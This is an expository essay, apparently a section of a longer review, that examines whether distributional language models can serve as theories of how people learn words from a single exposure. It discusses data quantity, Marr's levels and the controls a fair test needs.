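This comparison is unfair to the model in two ways. First, Herbelot and Baroni wanted to simulate a competent speaker who meets an unknown word, and an adult is a better match for that than a toddler. Someone who heard 561,000 words a month until the age of 20 would have heard about 135 million. The model's text is only 12 times as much, and the ratio would be smaller if we also counted what the person had read. Second, a model may need less text than researchers give it. Herbelot and Baroni used Wikipedia because it was available. Latent Semantic Analysis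 matched the average applicant on the synonym test after 4.6 million words, about a fifth of a three-year-old's total. Wang and colleagues used Minnow to train small models on 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, about a quarter of that total.

The last row of the table shows an advantage for the child that word counts don't measure. In those 13,000 hours, a figure based on Frank's assumption of 365 waking hours a month, she saw trays, colors and people reaching for things. Much of what she brings to the word "chromium" comes from that experience. A text-only model has to get whatever it can of this from sentences, which may be one reason it needs more of them.

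Both ways of counting are correct. Counting one exposure each for the person and the model is enough to test whether a learner with a vocabulary can add a word to it. Someone who claims that a model explains how people acquired that ability also needs to count the language each received earlier.

### Step-by-step learning and fast learning

Critics also object to how distributional models learn, which is easy to confuse with the objection about how much data they need. In *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) examined how the 1,000 most-cited articles that refer to Landauer and Dumais's paper describe vector models. (Marelli had also worked on the chimera study.) One common misconception they found was that all vector models are implausible learners because Latent Semantic Analysis is an implausible learner.

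Günther and colleagues accept the criticism of Latent Semantic Analysis itself. They add that rerunning it after every new text would force a listener to keep the entire table of raw counts, which the analysis is meant to condense. But they reply that later models do learn step by step. BEAGLE, a model from 2007, starts with random vectors and changes them with each new piece of text. Word2vec also learns step by step, and other researchers have shown that models of this type are mathematically equivalent to the Rescorla-Wagner model, an established account of how animals and people learn to associate events.

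In simplified form, the Rescorla-Wagner rule is

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the learner expected)

Suppose a dog hears a bell before each meal. Its expectation of food starts at 0, and the arrival of food counts as 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation is 0.1 after one meal, 0.19 after two, and first passes 0.5 after the seventh, when it reaches 0.52. With a learning rate of 0.6, it is 0.6 after one meal. But if the bell then rings once without food, the fast learner's expectation falls from 0.6 to 0.24, while the slow learner's falls from 0.52 to 0.47.

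So a model can learn one step at a time, by a rule that psychologists consider plausible, and still need many exposures. Günther and colleagues answer the complaint about batch learning but not the one about the quantity of data. Herbelot and Baroni raised the learning rate, but this brought the instability that Kabbach and colleagues found when Nonce2Vec learned several words in a row.

### Marr's levels

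Researchers disagree most about the premise that a model must match human efficiency. Those who reject it usually draw on David Marr, who studied vision and argued in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels. The computational level covers what the system works out and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents the information, and the implementational level covers its physical parts, such as neurons or chips. A cash register and a child counting on her fingers both add prices, so they do the same thing at the computational level, but they have almost nothing in common at the other two.

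van Rooij and Baggio (2021) describe this framework as remarkably productive, and warn that psychologists who concentrate on effects may lose sight of the capacities they want to explain. Fast mapping is a good example. A score above chance with four pictures is an effect, whereas the capacity is that of building up a vocabulary. A model could reproduce the score and tell us little about the capacity.

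Günther and colleagues use Marr's distinction to defend vector models. They argue that a model that predicts how similar people find two words, or which word speeds up their recognition of another, is a good description at the computational level, even if its steps are nothing like theirs. Landauer and Dumais had defended their matrix calculation in the same way. Levy and Goldberg's 2014 analysis of word2vec supports this defense. It showed that word2vec in effect condenses a table that compares how often words occur together with how often they would by chance, though it never builds that table. Counting and predicting therefore lead to much the same result, and the brain might reach it by another method.

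This defense applies when a model takes steps that no brain takes, or takes more or less time over them than a brain would. Whether it also applies when a model needs more text depends on what the model is supposed to explain. If the aim is to describe what an adult knows about words, the amount of text used to build the description hardly matters. But if the aim is to explain how people acquire that knowledge, the computation starts from a person's experience and ends with a vocabulary. The amount of experience is then part of the input, so a model that reaches the right vocabulary only after two centuries' worth of talk is performing a different computation.

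Several defenders of distributional models have the second aim. Lazaridou and colleagues present their model as an account of word learning, including the first encounter with a word. Günther and colleagues describe these models in general as a theory of how people acquire meanings, and they accept in a footnote that if the algorithmic level matters, the corpus should reflect a person's actual experience, preferably in both structure and size. The background space of Nonce2Vec does not meet this condition. Landauer and Dumais used an encyclopedia that was small enough but a poor match for what children hear.

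According to Frank, children need far fewer exposures per word as they get older, so even a theory of learning has no single level of human efficiency to match. A model with a fixed efficiency would be wrong at most ages. It would be more informative to test whether a model speeds up as children do, which the GPT-2 models that Frank trained did not.

A model can also match the course of development without matching the amount of input. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe a 2011 study in which Landauer and colleagues applied Latent Semantic Analysis to larger and larger parts of a corpus and measured how soon each word's vector came to resemble its final one. The vectors for words like "dog" and "turkey" did so early, while those for "electoral" and "productivity" needed most of the corpus. In a 2014 study, this measure correlated more strongly with the age at which people learn words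 than print frequency did. The evidence for neural networks is mixed. A 2023 study found that a network's predictions helped explain when children learn words, even after accounting for frequency, but Chang and Bergen found in 2022 that different factors predict when networks and children learn a word.

### What the models might be theories of

Lake and Murphy separate two claims that a defender of the models might make: that the models represent words in a way that functions like human knowledge of words, and that people learn words as the models do. They consider the second claim stronger and less plausible. They concentrate on the first, so corpus size plays only a small part in their case. They care about whether a word's representation supports the things people do with words, and they list five such things. The right-hand column below applies each to a reader who has just learned "wampimuk".

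| What people do with words | Lake and Murphy's example | With a new word |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what they see, or understand a description | "That knife is in the wrong place" | Telling a friend that there is a wampimuk behind the tree |
| Choose words to express a wish, goal or plan | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter" | Asking a zookeeper where the wampimuks are |
| Follow instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully" | Fetching the wampimuk and leaving the squirrel |
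| Combine words in new ways | "apartment dog" | Guessing what a wampimuk trap is for |
| Change their beliefs because of what someone says | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals" | Giving up the idea that it is a mammal on hearing that it has feathers |

Lake and Murphy concluded in 2020 that models trained only on text could not be the basis of a psychological theory of word meaning, however much text they had. They called for models with structured knowledge and a connection to perception and action. Their tests of GPT-2 and an early version of BERT are now mainly of historical interest, but most experiments on new words still measure little of what is on the list. The chimera ratings, for example, measure none of its five items directly.

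They also explain why lists of similar words can make a model seem to understand more than it does. If a model places an unknown word near "sculptor", "Acropolis" and "Parthenon", a reader can work out that it has to do with ancient Greek art. She does so using her own knowledge of Athens, which the list does not contain.

Lake and Murphy admit that there is no firm criterion for psychological plausibility. They suggest asking whether a model makes the same kinds of mistakes as people and has difficulty with the same things. For learning from one exposure, the evidence so far is mixed. The adults who read about the "prese" and the model that learned about gowns both had trouble with vague sentences. But people partly extend their avoidance of "the asleep cat" to invented adjectives, and GPT-5.4 did not. Vision-language models also kept applying a new name to altered shapes long after people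 had stopped.

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen reject the assumption that the models describe individual minds. They explain the distributional paradox, the success of models that have no contact with the world, by arguing that researchers have confused a language's meanings with the concepts in a speaker's head. Two people may connect "cat" with different memories and feelings, yet they can talk about cats without trouble because they share a pattern of use. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen treat a word's meaning as general directions for using it, and referring to a particular cat as something a speaker does with the word.

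On this view, distributional models describe the public pattern of word use. Its proponents compare them to a theory of airflow, which can be correct without explaining how engineers design aircraft, although each subject can learn from the other. The need for a large corpus is then not a defect, because a larger corpus is a better record of how a community uses its words. The view also implies that a model will predict a person's behavior only to the extent that her experience of language resembles the text the model was trained on.

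This position avoids the objection about exposures, but Contreras Kallens and Christiansen say openly that it requires supporters of distributional models to stop regarding them as models of cognition or the brain. That would mean giving up the claims about learning made by Landauer and Dumais and by Lazaridou and colleagues. It also leaves unanswered their original question of how each child comes to share the public pattern after hearing only a small sample of it.

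*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) sets a stricter standard than efficiency. It distinguishes functional models, which produce humanlike output, from structural models, whose internal organization and processes must also correspond to those of humans. It places all the main current AI systems in the functional group. By this standard, matching a child's efficiency would be at most a necessary condition for explaining the child's learning, because a model could learn words from exactly as many exposures by a completely different mechanism.

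Frank and Goodman (2025), in *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence*, are more optimistic. They note that current AI models, unlike earlier cognitive models, can work with much the same stimuli as people, such as pictures and sentences. They think the most exciting opportunity is to use AI models as cognitive models, provided that researchers train them on human-scale input and test them with careful experiments. Rather than reject a model because its developers used a trillion words, researchers can train it on the input a child gets and see what it learns.

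### What a fair test has to control

A test of learning from one exposure can mislead in at least six ways, and each of them has caused trouble in published work.

The word has to be new to the learner, and ideally the concept should be new too. "Insulin" was not new to Nonce2Vec in this sense, because the background space was built from texts that mention it. "Yerge" was only a new name for a magazine, but the chimeras were also new concepts.

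Researchers need to know how informative the exposure is, and it is best to vary this deliberately. Otherwise, a low score, such as Nonce2Vec's on the chimeras, may mean either that the learner is poor or that the sentences contained no useful information about the word's meaning.

The test needs a delay so that it measures retention as well as referent selection. A model's weights do not change while it is switched off, so its delay should be measured by the amount of further training. At Frank's average rate, a child hears about 130,000 words in a week, so a comparable test would train the model on another 130,000 words before testing it on the new word.

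The learner should also have to use the word in a new way, for example by judging a new sentence or finding another object of the same kind. If the claim is about children, the test has to show whether the learner can link the word to an object, by offering a choice among equally unfamiliar objects. Vong and Lake's test of a single pairing did not offer that choice.

Researchers need to know how much earlier input a learner had. They can count the words in a model's training text, but for children they usually have to estimate the amount or use vocabulary size as a rough substitute.

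| What to control | Tests with people | Tests with models |
|---|---|---|
| New word | Chimeras, koba | Minnow models trained from scratch, Korean words coined after the training cutoff |
| Informativeness | Clear and vague sentences about the "prese", muted videos of parents | Contexts scored for "gown", informative words in definitions |
| Delay | Chromium (a week or more), koba (up to a month) | Nonce2Vec learning words one after another, Vong and Lake's single pairing early in training |
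| New uses | New sentences with "prese", Waxman and Booth's similar objects | Minnow's noun and verb test, "glempkit" and "tropmir" |
| Reference | Chromium, koba, Horst and Samuelson's "cheem" | MEBench, networks trained on spoken words and pictures |
| Earlier input | Chromium (children with many and few color words), Thom and Sandhofer's color training | Minnow models trained on speech to children |

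None of these tests meets all six demands. Among the studies of children, the chromium experiment comes closest, but it tested only 19 children and did not vary how informative the teacher's request was. The Minnow models trained from scratch were tested on new words and new sentences after a modest amount of earlier input, but without visual input or a delay.

A study could combine the two by training a model on recordings of one child's surroundings, inserting a single scene in which someone names an unfamiliar object, and continuing training on the next week's recordings. Researchers could then test whether the model can find another object of that kind among several equally new ones, and give children of the same age the same scene, wait and choice.
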